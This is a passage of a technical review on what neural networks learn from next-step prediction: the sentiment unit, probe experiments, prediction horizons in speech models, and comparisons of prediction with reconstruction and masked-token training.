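To test whether the network uses the unit when it predicts, Radford and colleagues held the unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated reviews one character at a time. With the unit at 1, the network's reviews included one that begins "Just what I was looking for" and praises a pair of trousers. With the unit at −1, it produced complaints about a blank package and "a waste of time and money".

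This shows that the network's predictions depend on the unit, which a probe's accuracy could not establish. The negative reviews are stronger evidence than the positive ones. The training data contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews, so the network would probably have written mostly positive reviews anyway. The effect was incomplete, since some of the negative samples contain praise, such as "Great little item".

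The evidence is still limited. The paper prints five samples for each setting and does not count how many generated reviews had the intended sentiment. It also has no control that fixes some other unit. The researchers held the unit's value fixed at every step, so the test does not show how the network would update a changed value as it read more text. Testing that, as in the harder test described earlier for the two-source process, would give better evidence about whether the unit works as a running estimate.

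The experiment also doesn't show whether the network depends on the unit. Removing the unit would test this, but the result can be misleading when other units hold the same information. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) gives an example from later models. Removing 50 neurons associated with grammatical gender in Spanish produced an error rate of 1%, while shifting the values of 50 neurons from the same ranking produced an error rate of 49%. A network can evidently work without a group of neurons and still make many errors when their values are shifted.

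Even a large effect from removing the unit would not show that a network has to learn such a unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the rest of a trained network has adapted to the unit's presence. They had earlier penalised class selectivity in units during training and found that networks mostly did not need it. The same approach could work here, by training a review predictor with a penalty on units that follow sentiment and checking whether its predictions get worse.

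Researchers have since looked for similar structure in transformers. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) traces the idea of emotion neurons back to Radford and colleagues and describes later work that found such neurons in Llama models. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) and *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) instead study directions that combine many units.

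### Where the features stop helping

The probe's advantage shrinks as labels become plentiful. On 598,000 Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. Using 10,000 times as many labels added only a little over one percentage point. With all the labels, the probe reached 95.22%, below the 95.64% reached by a linear classifier that used the 500,000 most frequent words and short phrases, with no pretraining.

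The early plateau is consistent with the sentiment unit. If one number already separates most positive texts from negative ones, the probe has little to learn beyond which unit to use and where to put the threshold. After that, extra labels can help only if the frozen state holds more information about the task. Radford and colleagues suspect that it holds too little about hospitality, location and atmosphere, which matter in Yelp reviews but rarely come up in product reviews. They also note that a linear classifier on fixed features must eventually stop improving, while a network that can change its features may keep improving.

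The features help less as the text becomes less like a review. On Rotten Tomatoes sentences, the probe reached 86.9%, compared with 79.5% for the best version of SkipThought. On customer reviews, it reached 91.4% to SkipThought's 83.1%, although some of those reviews were almost certainly in the network's training text. The probe was only slightly ahead at separating subjective sentences from objective ones, with 94.6% to 93.7%. On MPQA, a collection of short expressions of opinion, SkipThought was slightly ahead, with 89.3% to 88.5%.

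The network did worst at judging how closely two sentences are related in meaning. The test, called SICK, uses descriptions of pictures and videos, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". The network's predicted scores had a correlation of 0.792 with human ratings, compared with 0.858 for SkipThought. Predicting product reviews, which the network was trained to do, doesn't particularly require representing such subjects in detail. On another test, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, the network scored 75.0%, compared with 73.0% for plain SkipThought and 77.4% for the best method in the comparison.

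These comparisons do not separate the effects of the training text and the training task, because SkipThought differs in both. They are consistent, though, with the requirement in Saunshi and colleagues' theorem that the pretraining text should cover the texts of the new task.

In *Practical Text Classification With Large Pre-Trained Language Models*, Kant, Puri and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned networks that had learned from the same Amazon reviews. One test used tweets about a company. Many were about video games, where words such as "kill" and "sick" are not necessarily negative. Average accuracy over negative, neutral and positive tweets was 81.2% for a fine-tuned transformer and 78.2% for a fine-tuned multiplicative LSTM. The 8,192-unit network from Puri and colleagues scored 77.3%, even though it had the best result of the three on the Treebank's film-review sentences.

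### A classifier without the unit

Donnelly and Roegiest used the weights that Radford and colleagues had released and trained three probes on each of four datasets. The first probe used all the units, the second used all except the sentiment unit, and the third used only the sentiment unit.

| Features | Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
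| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

The probes without the unit lost at most 0.7 points, and they beat the unit alone on every dataset. The difference on the Treebank is only about two test sentences, which is weak evidence for Donnelly and Roegiest's suggestion that including the unit hurts performance there. They also searched for other harmful units by deleting each of the 4,096 units in turn. The best deletion raised Treebank accuracy to 92.15%, but with that many attempts, one is likely to gain a few sentences by luck.

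They then drew 100 units at random, trained a probe on those, and repeated this 1,000 times. Most of the random sets were more accurate than the sentiment unit. A random set has about a 2% chance of including that unit, so its presence cannot explain why most sets did better. Some other single units also came close to its accuracy.

Together, 100 arbitrary units can beat the single unit that best tracks sentiment, because weak evidence adds up quickly. If each of 101 units identified the sentiment correctly only 56% of the time, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 89% of the time. Real units make overlapping errors, which reduces the gain from combining them, but a probe can also improve on a simple vote by giving the better units more weight. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) likewise finds that randomly chosen neurons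 do well on some complex tasks, and attributes this to information being spread across the network and partly duplicated.

Donnelly and Roegiest conclude that the unit does not contain all, or even most, of the knowledge needed to detect sentiment. They are right that it doesn't contain all of it, but the claim that it doesn't contain most of it is harder to defend. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy on the Treebank, and the unit alone achieves more than nine-tenths of the full probe's improvement over guessing. On IMDB, it achieves nearly all of that improvement. When a network stores the same information repeatedly, one unit can contain most of it even if the other units do too.

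The experiment also shows less about the network than about the probe. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the probe's inputs, but the network still had it while processing the text. In a recurrent network, each unit's output at one step can affect every other unit at the next, so the remaining 4,095 units may have encoded sentiment partly because of the sentiment unit's earlier outputs. Leavitt and Morcos cite the result as evidence that removing the unit barely affects the network's ability to detect sentiment, but testing that would require removing it before the network processes the text.

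Whether the network stores sentiment only in this unit hardly matters to someone building a classifier. The sentiment unit is convenient when there are only a few labels, and using all the units is more accurate when there are thousands. The question matters a great deal for the claim that next-step training created a single place for sentiment. The generation test and the repeated training runs support the claim that one unit follows sentiment closely and influences predictions, but they don't show that the network stores sentiment nowhere else.

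### The last state or the average

All the results so far use the state at the end of the text. Radford and colleagues noticed that their method did relatively worse on whole documents than on sentences, and suggested that the network concentrates on the last few sentences. They describe the unit as an estimate of local sentiment, which changes as the text goes on. In OpenAI's example, "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the unit becomes more negative after "lost" and then changes more at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

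Donnelly and Roegiest compared the last state with the mean of the states at all steps, and with a vector that joins the two. To test how easily the end of a text can mislead each version, they trained the probes on ordinary texts, then added "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test text and kept the original labels.

| Test texts | Last state | Mean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treebank, unchanged | 91.76% | 88.03% | 91.76% |
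| Treebank with "Wonderful" | 52.17% | 89.13% | 53.93% |
| Treebank with "Terrible" | 72.16% | 89.02% | 73.31% |
| IMDB, unchanged | 92.28% | 92.82% | 93.86% |
| IMDB with one positive word | 91.16% | 92.87% | 93.50% |
| IMDB with one negative word | 90.69% | 92.91% | 93.07% |
| IMDB with ten positive words | 50.30% | 89.73% | 61.25% |
| IMDB with ten negative words | 53.17% | 92.68% | 81.29% |

On unchanged Treebank sentences, the last state is almost four points better than the mean. Adding one word after the sentence removes that advantage. About half of the Treebank's test sentences are positive, so 52.17% is close to what a classifier would get by labeling every sentence positive.

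One extra word has little effect on the last state for IMDB reviews, but ten words lower its accuracy to about chance. Donnelly and Roegiest note that the reviews are roughly ten times as long as the sentences. One word added to a 22-word sentence and ten words added to a 241-word review both make up about 4% of the text. It is not obvious why the proportion should matter to a state that changes step by step. A long review may leave more extreme values in the network's memory, which then take longer to reverse.

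Next-step training partly explains the failure, since praise is more likely to follow "Wonderful" in a review. The added word also changes what the text means. A person who read a lukewarm sentence followed by "Wonderful" might well call it positive, or take the word as sarcasm, so the original label would no longer be clearly right. But it is a real weakness that ten words at the end of a long review can outweigh everything before them.

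The mean is more stable because the added words contribute only a small share of the states. But it is less accurate than the last state on short texts. Donnelly and Roegiest suspect that short reviews end before the mean has settled. Another possible reason is that the verdict can come late, as in "I wanted to love this film, but it bored me", so that most of the states in the mean come from before it. On IMDB, where reviewers have room to repeat themselves, the mean is slightly more accurate than the last state. Oddly, the mean also does about a point better on the Treebank when either word is added, and the paper does not explain why.

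Joining the two vectors gives the best accuracy on unchanged IMDB reviews, 93.86%, so the earlier part of a review evidently contains information that the last state has lost or made hard to read. ULMFiT's classifier also joins the last state to pooled ones. But the combination keeps much of the last state's weakness, because the probe learned its weights on ordinary reviews, where relying on the last state is harmless, and nothing in that training favored the more stable vector. The usual test set therefore shows the combination's higher accuracy but not its much greater sensitivity to how a text ends.

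Some errors are unrelated to the end of the text. Between 30% and 40% of the misclassified examples were the same whether the classifier used the last state or the mean. Many of those that Donnelly and Roegiest examined express an opinion indirectly. One compares a film to several famous authors and directors put through a blender.

The mean is also vulnerable to larger additions, such as the Wikipedia padding that Maini and colleagues added at test time. Padding did much less harm to networks trained on padded text. When two-thirds of each training and test text came from Wikipedia, with the review in the middle, mean pooling reached 84.1% on IMDB with 10,000 training examples, compared with 87.1% on unpadded reviews. However, training could adjust all the weights in those networks, while a frozen predictor's weights stay fixed.

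Adding random words to the end of the training texts might still help the last-state probe. Donnelly and Roegiest altered only the test texts, so training did not penalize the probe for relying on units that respond strongly to the latest word. If other units still hold the sentiment of the earlier text, a probe trained on altered texts could learn to use those instead. If that probe also failed, it would be much better evidence that the last word had erased the earlier sentiment from the state, or at least left it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

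## Speech and how far ahead the network predicts

Speech is a clear example of how a network can predict well but learn little about the label. Most systems cut a recording into frames, each a list of the sound's energy in different frequency bands. *Learning Speech Representations with Variational Predictive Coding* (Yeh, Bell and Tang, 2026) uses a typical setting, with a new frame every 10 milliseconds and 25 milliseconds of audio in each. Neighbouring frames therefore share 15 milliseconds of audio, and they would be similar even without the overlap. A network can predict the next frame well by copying the last one, without knowing the word or the speaker.

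Dai and Le suspected that next-word prediction was too short-term an objective for text. Speech researchers have tested a similar idea by changing the prediction horizon, which is how many frames ahead the network predicts. Predicting several frames ahead gives better features for recognising speech sounds than predicting one frame ahead, but predicting 20 frames ahead usually gives worse ones. The case for a longer horizon is much weaker for recognising the speaker.

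### What a longer horizon should change

Suppose each frame is a single number, the sum of a part m set by the label and a part that drifts, keeping on average 70% of its value from one step to the next. If the label never changes, the best forecast n steps ahead for a predictor that knows m is

$$\hat{x}_{t+n} = 0.7^n x_t + (1 - 0.7^n)\, m$$

When the predictor forecasts one step ahead, it puts most of the weight on the last frame. By ten steps ahead, the drifting part has faded and nearly all the weight is on m, so the predictor can gain much more from inferring the label.

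Some labels change during the recording, such as which phone is being spoken. A phone is a single speech sound, like the "sh" in "she". *Improved Speech Representations with Multi-Target Autoregressive Predictive Coding* (Chung and Glass, 2020) gives the average length of a phone as about seven frames. If each step has a one-in-seven chance of starting a new, unrelated phone, and m averages zero over all phones, the weight on m becomes $(6/7)^n - 0.7^n$.

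| Weight on the label, by steps ahead | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label that lasts for the whole recording | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Label that lasts seven frames on average | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The 70% is invented, so the exact numbers don't matter. But the example implies that predicting further ahead should keep improving speaker classification, while phone classification should stop improving after a few steps.

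### Predicting one frame, n steps ahead

Chung, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning*, call their method autoregressive predictive coding, or APC. They trained LSTMs with one to four layers on 360 hours of read English from 921 speakers. At each step i, the network outputs a guess $y_i$, a linear function of its top hidden state, and the loss compares this guess with the frame n steps later:

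$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{T-n} |x_{i+n} - y_i|$$

With n = 1 this is ordinary next-step prediction.

They then froze the networks and tested the features on phone and speaker labels, using other collections of speech. Each frame has its own phone label, so they used a linear classifier to label frames separately. Because the speaker label applies to a whole recording, they averaged the hidden states over all frames. To decide whether two recordings had the same speaker, they compared the averages after a linear projection fitted with speaker labels. The speaker errors below are equal error rates, measured at the threshold where false matches are accepted at the same rate as true matches are rejected.

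| Error, by steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, one-layer network | 39.4% | 36.5% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 37.7% |
| Phone, top of three layers | 37.2% | 36.7% | 33.5% | 36.1% | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| Phone, top of four layers | 36.2% | 34.4% | 34.5% | 35.3% | 36.9% | 39.6% |
| Speaker, top of three layers | 5.21% | 4.93% | 4.43% | 4.57% | 5.79% | 6.21% |
| Speaker, bottom of three layers | 3.43% | 3.86% | 3.79% | 3.86% | 4.07% | 4.86% |

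The phone results fit the invented example fairly well. Chung and colleagues conclude that predicting about three steps ahead works best, but the table shows only that one step is clearly too short for the shallower networks and twenty is too long for all of them. The one-layer network did equally well at three and ten steps, and a two-layer network did equally well at two and ten. Chung and colleagues also don't mention repeating the runs.

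Even the networks trained with n = 1 learned to do more than copy. A linear probe on any of the LSTMs had a lower phone error than classifiers trained on the raw frames, which had 50.0% for a linear classifier and 41.3% for a nonlinear one with three hidden layers. Some of this advantage could come from the architecture, since Chung and colleagues did not test an untrained LSTM. They cite an LSTM trained directly on the labels, with a small amount of look-ahead, that did far better, reaching 16.3%.

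The speaker results contradict the example. In the bottom layer, the best horizon was a single step, and in the top layer the error was higher at 20 steps than at one. This may be because Chung and colleagues rescaled each speaker's frames to zero mean and the same variance, which removes the constant difference between speakers, the m in the formula. The best guess for a distant frame is close to an average frame, so after rescaling it is nearly the same for every speaker. Details of a voice may still help predict the next frame or two. The experiment therefore doesn't show that long horizons are bad for recognising speakers in general, and repeating it without the rescaling would be a simple test of this explanation.

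Chung and Glass trained similar recurrent networks with different prediction horizons, then used a linear classifier on their hidden states to identify the phone at the current frame and at 5, 10 and 15 frames before and after it. For the phone 15 frames back, which is about two phones ago, the error was 56.1% for a network trained with n = 1 and 44.6% for one trained with n = 7, compared with 83.3% for a raw frame. For the phone five frames ahead, the errors were almost equal, at 56.5% and 56.3%. So the longer horizon improved the network's memory of past phones more than its prediction of future ones. Under the short-memory theorem, a good next-step predictor can forget earlier input, and training on a harder prediction task evidently reduced forgetting here.

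At n = 9 the benefit shrank. The error for the phone 15 frames back rose to 51.0%, and the error for the current phone was 36.9%, higher than at n = 1. Chung and Glass suggest that a frame nine steps ahead is almost independent of the input so far, which would make the training signal at that distance mostly noise.

### Picking the true future from false ones

APC has to predict all 80 numbers in a frame, including details irrelevant to any label. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, avoid this by training the network only to pick out the true future from a set of alternatives. They point out that an image can contain thousands of bits of information while its class, one of 1,024, contains ten, so a model that reproduces every detail uses most of its capacity on details irrelevant to the class.

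Their method, contrastive predictive coding or CPC, works like this on speech:

1. An encoder with five convolutional layers turns the raw sound wave into a vector $z_t$ every 10 milliseconds.
2. A GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM but simpler, reads these vectors and keeps a state $c_t$ of 256 numbers.
3. For each step k from 1 to 12, a separate learned matrix $W_k$ turns $c_t$ into a guess at the vector k steps later.
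4. The network compares this guess with the true vector and with false ones taken from elsewhere in the batch. The score of a candidate z is $f_k(z, c_t) = \exp(z^\top W_k c_t)$.
5. Training raises the true vector's share of the total score.

With N candidates, of which one is the true future, the loss for step k is

$$L_k = -\log \frac{f_k(z_{t+k}, c_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_k(z_j, c_t)}$$

If the true vector scores 6 and two false ones score 1 each, its share is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. Guessing at random among N candidates gives a loss of log N. After training, log N minus the average loss is a lower bound on the information that $c_t$ holds about the future frame.

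van den Oord and colleagues trained on 100 hours of speech and fitted linear probes to $c_t$. They also ran both a random-weight control and a from-scratch baseline, a combination missing from most of the text experiments.

| Features | Phone accuracy (41 classes) | Speaker accuracy (251 speakers) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 27.6% | 1.87% |
| MFCCs, a standard hand-designed summary of a frame | 39.7% | 17.6% |
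| CPC | 64.6% | 97.4% |
| Same architecture trained on the labels | 74.6% | 98.5% |

The untrained network did worse than the hand-designed features, so the architecture explains very little of CPC's accuracy. A probe with one hidden layer reached 72.5% on phones, so some of the phone information was present but not linearly readable. The speaker probe used the state at a single moment, not an average over the recording. A label for the whole recording can therefore be readable from one state, if that state follows about a second of speech. The speaker probe's 97.4% accuracy may be partly due to differences in microphones and rooms, which a network could use to tell familiar speakers apart.

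The number of steps predicted made an enormous difference to the phone probe:

| Steps predicted | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone accuracy | 28.5% | 57.6% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 63.8% |

Training with two prediction steps barely raised accuracy above the untrained network's 27.6%. A possible reason, judging from the layer sizes, is that each encoder vector covers about 29 milliseconds of sound, so the vectors one and two steps ahead both include audio the network has already processed. The network could identify them by matching the shared audio. The vector three steps ahead is the first with no overlap, and accuracy doubled when training used four steps.

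In this table, a network that predicts 12 steps also predicts the 11 nearer ones, so some of the gain could come from having more targets rather than from the longer horizon. Chung and colleagues also got the opposite trend when they reran CPC on ready-made frames. When they trained on all the steps up to n, phone error rose from 42.9% for n = 2 to 49.1% for n = 20. Ready-made frames already contain a good deal of phonetic information, whereas the original encoder had to learn everything from the sound wave, so an easy shortcut probably hurt it more. The very large benefit of looking beyond two steps may therefore be specific to raw audio.

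Phone accuracy also depends on where the false futures come from. When they all came from other recordings, by a mixture of speakers, accuracy was 57.3%, and the network could often pick the true future by the voice alone. When they all came from the same recording as the true future, the voice was no help, and accuracy rose to 65.2%. Chung and colleagues expect using the same recording to discourage the network from learning about the speaker. van den Oord and colleagues don't report speaker accuracy for these versions, or for different numbers of steps, so their experiments don't show whether predicting further ahead improves it.

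### A task where the future is certain

In speech, a longer horizon removes shortcuts but also makes the target less predictable. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, study a task in which a longer horizon doesn't make the target less predictable. A network receives a position s in a row of S positions and a jump a between −A and A, and must output the position s + a. Every position and every jump has its own arbitrary input code, so the inputs don't indicate that position 4 is next to position 5. The largest jump, A, is the prediction horizon. Ratzon and Barak varied A, the length of the row and the number of layers, and examined the last hidden layer.

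A network can solve this task perfectly by memorising every combination. With small jumps, the hidden states had no clear order even though the predictions were right. With jumps of up to half the row, the hidden states of deep networks lay along a line in the order of the positions. The jump length needed for this grew roughly in proportion to the number of positions.

The proposed explanation starts from earlier theory, which shows that training a deep linear network favours solutions that use few independent directions, and that adding layers strengthens this tendency. A longer horizon makes such solutions more useful. Short jumps link each position only to its neighbours, and describing all these links takes many directions. When jumps are long, each position leads to a large part of the row, and a few smooth patterns describe most of the links. The strongest pattern corresponds to adding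 position and jump as numbers.

For positions arranged in a ring, they derive an approximate formula for the effective number of directions in the best linear predictor:

$$\frac{S^3}{m\,(S^2 + mS - m^2)}, \qquad m = 2A+1$$

With 100 positions, this gives about 32 for jumps of one position and about 2 for jumps of up to 20. They could not prove the same result for a row with two ends, though their measurements there looked similar.

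The recurrent check used a row of 30 positions. A linear recurrent network received the starting position once, then only the moves, and had to give the position after each step. The strongest direction in its weights corresponded to the position only when the sequences were long. This setup is closer to ordinary sequence prediction, but it is still very different from an LSTM processing speech, because each sequence repeated the same move until it reached the end of the row and the network had no nonlinearity.

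In the MNIST check, the network received an image of a digit and a number to add, and had to generate an image of the sum. A linear regression could read the target digit more accurately from the hidden features of networks trained with larger numbers. These networks also did better on combinations that Ratzon and Barak had left out of training. The results varied widely among the 3,000 networks, and the analysis excluded those that generated poor images. Raising the limit on the number to add also gave the networks more combinations to learn from, so distance was not the only thing that changed.

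These results show that a longer horizon can reorganise the hidden features even when short-horizon predictions are already perfect. They don't show how far ahead a speech network should predict, because its input doesn't include how the speaker will continue, and its targets become less predictable with distance. Even in the artificial task, predicting further ahead did not always help. In one kind of network, the features were simplest with jumps of about half the row and became more complicated with longer jumps. Ratzon and Barak found a similar optimum in several settings but did not explain it.

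### Extra losses for very long sequences

Another way to stop a recurrent network from forgetting is to test its memory during training. In *Learning Longer-term Dependencies in RNNs with Auxiliary Losses*, Trinh, Dai and colleagues fed images to an LSTM one pixel at a time, picked a random point in each sequence, and gave the LSTM's state at that point to a small helper network. The helper reconstructed a stretch of earlier pixels in one version and predicted the pixels that followed, one at a time, in the other. They trained on the helper's loss alone for 100 passes through the data, then on that loss and the labels together.

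Some runs passed the training signal back through the whole sequence, and others cut it off after 300 steps, which saves memory. "Scrambled MNIST" is MNIST with the pixels of every digit rearranged in the same random order. CIFAR-10 is the set of photographs that Dai and Le used.

| Training | MNIST | Scrambled MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, whole sequence | 98.3% | 89.4% | 58.8% |
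| Labels only, 300 steps | 11.3% | 88.8% | 49.0% |
| With prediction, 300 steps | 95.4% | 92.5% | 64.7% |
| With reconstruction, 300 steps | 96.4% | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| With prediction, whole sequence | 98.0% | 92.8% | 67.6% |
| With reconstruction, whole sequence | 98.4% | 95.2% | 72.2% |

The 11.3% accuracy is close to chance. The last 300 pixels of an MNIST image are mostly blank, so the labels alone gave the LSTM almost nothing to learn from. Adding the extra losses fixed this, and on the two harder tasks it worked better than full training on the labels. When photographs of dogs were stretched into longer sequences, the accuracy of an LSTM trained on labels fell to chance at about 9,000 pixels, while the reconstruction version lost almost no accuracy between 12,000 and 16,000.

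Most of the gain depended on also training the network on the labels. When Trinh and colleagues stopped the label loss from changing the LSTM, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 34.9% with prediction and 37.7% with reconstruction. Both are well above the 10% expected from guessing, but there was no random-weight control, so some of that accuracy could come from the architecture. Reconstructing 20 short stretches instead of one long one raised accuracy from 37.7% to 41.6%.

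Training on both losses together also improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the sequences are about 25 times as long as the pen strokes on which de Jong found no benefit. Without joint training, the reconstruction version's accuracy fell by more than 3.6 points. But on DBpedia's short texts, Trinh and colleagues left out joint training because it slightly reduced accuracy.

Chung and Glass applied the same idea to speech, adding a helper network that had to go back over a stretch of frames starting 7 to 20 frames earlier. When the main network predicted seven frames ahead, this reduced the error for the current phone from 32.1% to 27.8% and the error for the phone five frames later from 56.3% to 46.8%. When the main network predicted one frame ahead, the error for the current phone fell only from 33.7% to 33.1%. Remembering more of the past apparently helped the network anticipate later phones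 when the prediction task was hard enough to require that memory.

### Speech models now, and the choice of horizon

The leading speech models mostly learn by predicting hidden stretches of audio. Yeh and colleagues describe HuBERT's objective, predicting the sound categories of those stretches, as the best known for learning speech features. CPC is one of HuBERT's predecessors, by way of the contrastive model wav2vec 2.0. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) trains HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 from scratch to track when and in which layers phones and pitch become readable. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) finds that a single frame's features also describe the neighbouring phones, in separate directions, so a linear probe can tell the current phone from the one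 before it.

Predicting the future is still competitive for some labels. When Yeh and colleagues changed only the prediction task, predicting 40 milliseconds ahead gave a higher phone error than filling gaps (15.5% against 11.3%) but a slightly lower speaker recognition error (13.6% against 14.4%).

Predicting far ahead is also not essential. *Representing Speech Through Autoregressive Prediction of Cochlear Tokens* (Tuckute, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) converts sound into about 200 tokens per second, each one of 8,192 possible codes, and trains a transformer called AuriStream to predict only the next token, 5 milliseconds ahead. The paper compares AuriStream's frozen features with those of other models, including WavLM, a gap-filling model similar to HuBERT. The comparison uses labels for whole recordings: what the speaker wants, which command word the recording contains, who is speaking,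 and with what emotion.

| Frozen features | Intent | Keyword | Speaker | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APC | 74.7% | 91.0% | 60.4% | 59.3% |
| AuriStream, 101 million parameters | 92.0% | 94.0% | 79.1% | 59.3% |
| AuriStream, 970 million parameters | 98.0% | 95.3% | 81.1% | 67.5% |
| WavLM-large, 317 million parameters | 99.3% | 97.9% | 95.5% | 70.6% |

AuriStream's horizon is shorter than any that Chung and colleagues tried, yet it clearly beats APC at classifying intent and speaker. Scale must be part of the reason, since AuriStream learned from 60,000 hours of speech. Predicting tokens may also help. Copying the last frame gives a small error on smooth measurements, but a copied token is wrong whenever the code changes, so training pushes the network harder to learn what makes the code change. A version that predicts further ahead might have done better still, but Tuckute and colleagues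 did not train one.

For a small network that predicts smooth frames, the best horizon for classifying phones seems to lie between the point where frames stop overlapping and the length of one phone, or roughly 30 to 70 milliseconds. The features get worse at 200 milliseconds. Longer horizons may suit labels that last longer, such as a word or an emotion, if the label still affects the sound that far ahead, but none of these experiments varied the horizon for such labels. For speaker labels, the choice of layer mattered more than the horizon in APC. Using the bottom layer instead of the top one cut the error from 5.21% to 3.43% at n = 1. Trying another layer also requires only a new probe, while trying another horizon requires retraining the whole network.

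## Next-step prediction compared with reconstruction and gap-filling

A network can also learn from unlabelled data by reconstructing its input or by filling gaps in it, so good features after next-step training may not be due to prediction. Testing this requires comparing networks that differ only in their training task. On videos of rotating faces, prediction gave better features than reconstruction. On text, models trained to fill gaps usually make better classifiers after fine-tuning, but much of their advantage seems to come from using the text on both sides of each word, and the advantage is small when the task is to label a single sentence.

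### Identifying rotating faces

Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2015), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Structure using Predictive Generative Networks*, trained a network on 4,000 short videos of computer-generated heads. Each video shows a different random face turning about its vertical axis, from a random starting angle at a steady speed of up to 30 degrees per frame. Convolutional layers compress each frame and pass the result to an LSTM with 1,024 units. After five frames, further layers turn the LSTM's hidden state into a prediction of the sixth.

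Suppose a head is 40 degrees from facing the camera and turns towards it by 20 degrees per frame. Copying the last frame would give a large error. To draw the next frame, the network needs the angle, the speed and the shape of the head, such as how far the nose sticks out. The angle changes in every frame while the shape stays the same, so a state that stores the two separately would work for the whole video and make the same face easier to recognise from a new angle. The loss encourages this separation but does not guarantee it.

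The main control used the same architecture and videos, but it received all six frames and had to reproduce the sixth. The frame's 22,500 pixels had to pass through 1,024 units, so the control could not simply copy them. But a compressed record of that one view is enough for reconstruction, and shape and angle can stay mixed together in that record.

Software generated each face from a list of numbers, the face's principal components. Lotter and colleagues fitted a linear regression to predict these numbers, along with the starting angle and speed, from the frozen hidden state. The table gives r², the share of the variation that the regression explains.

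| Training task | Angle | Speed | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.994 | 0.986 | 0.877 | 0.826 | 0.723 | 0.705 |
| Reconstruction | 0.943 | 0.927 | 0.834 | 0.772 | 0.655 | 0.635 |

Prediction did better on every measure, though by only 0.04 to 0.07 on the face components. An untrained network already did fairly well, with an r² of about 0.83, but the paper doesn't make clear whether this figure is for the first face component or for speed. If it is for the face component, reconstruction training added almost nothing and prediction added about 0.05. Some components became harder to read from the network's features early in training, while it was learning angle and speed, so stopping a predictor too soon could have left it with worse features for identity than an untrained network.

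To test classification, Lotter and colleagues generated 50 faces and made still images of each at 12 angles, from one profile to the other. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the frozen features at some angles and tested it at others. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. The paper gives the accuracies only as curves, but these clearly show that the predictor trained on squared pixel error did best for every number of training images, ahead of every reconstruction network. All the trained networks beat random weights. The predictor's advantage was largest when the classifier had only a few views of each face to learn from.

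There were four reconstruction networks. The first was the control described above. The second had the same architecture but trained on videos in which nothing moved. The last two reconstructed single frames and replaced the LSTM with an ordinary layer, matched in either the number of weights or the number of units. The first is the most informative because it trained on the same moving faces as the predictor. Its lower accuracy suggests that exposure to rotating faces is less useful than training to predict the rotation. The comparison was slightly unfair, though, because the classifier used the LSTM's state at the fifth step and this control had trained to produce its picture after the sixth.

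Lotter and colleagues also trained a predictor with an adversarial loss, in which a second network is trained to distinguish predicted frames from real ones. Its faces had sharp eyes and ears where the first predictor's were blurred, although its mistakes were often realistic faces that didn't quite match the one in the video. Its features were moderately worse for identification, which agrees with the argument for contrastive prediction in speech that much of the detail in a frame is irrelevant to the label.

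The set-up favours prediction in several ways. Only the face, the starting angle and the speed vary between videos, and once the network has inferred them, the next frame is certain. The classification test used faces from the same software and over the same range of angles as the videos. In real video, lighting, expression and background also change, and a predictor could lower its loss greatly by modelling those instead of the face. Rotation is also the change that the classifier had to ignore. Predicting rotation might help much less in recognising a face under new lighting.

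Plain reconstruction is also a fairly weak baseline, although it did about as well as next-word prediction on the film reviews Dai and Le used. Lotter and colleagues point out that there are better ways to train a reconstruction network, such as corrupting the input and having the network recover the original. Filling gaps in text is a task of this kind.

### Text models of equal size

A model trained on gap-filling, such as BERT, attends to the text on both sides of each word, so its hidden state at that word can draw on the whole text. A next-token model attends only to the left, which limits its hidden state to information from that word and the ones before it. Gap-filling also gives less training signal per text, because only the masked tokens count towards the loss, whereas next-token training uses every token.

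Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained models of both kinds with 210 million, 610 million and 1 billion parameters. They used the same 100 billion tokens of English web text, in the same order, for every model. They then fine-tuned each model on three classification tasks, trying six learning rates and averaging over five runs. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The masked-token models in this table were trained with 40% of tokens hidden.

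| Size | Training | Sentiment | Same question | Follows or contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210M | Masked token | 90.4% | 85.5% | 78.7% |
| 210M | Next token | 90.0% | 83.8% | 74.6% |
| 610M | Masked token | 91.4% | 87.0% | 82.6% |
| 610M | Next token | 91.1% | 84.1% | 75.5% |
| 1B | Masked token | 92.9% | 87.4% | 84.4% |
| 1B | Next token | 92.5% | 83.7% | 71.9% |

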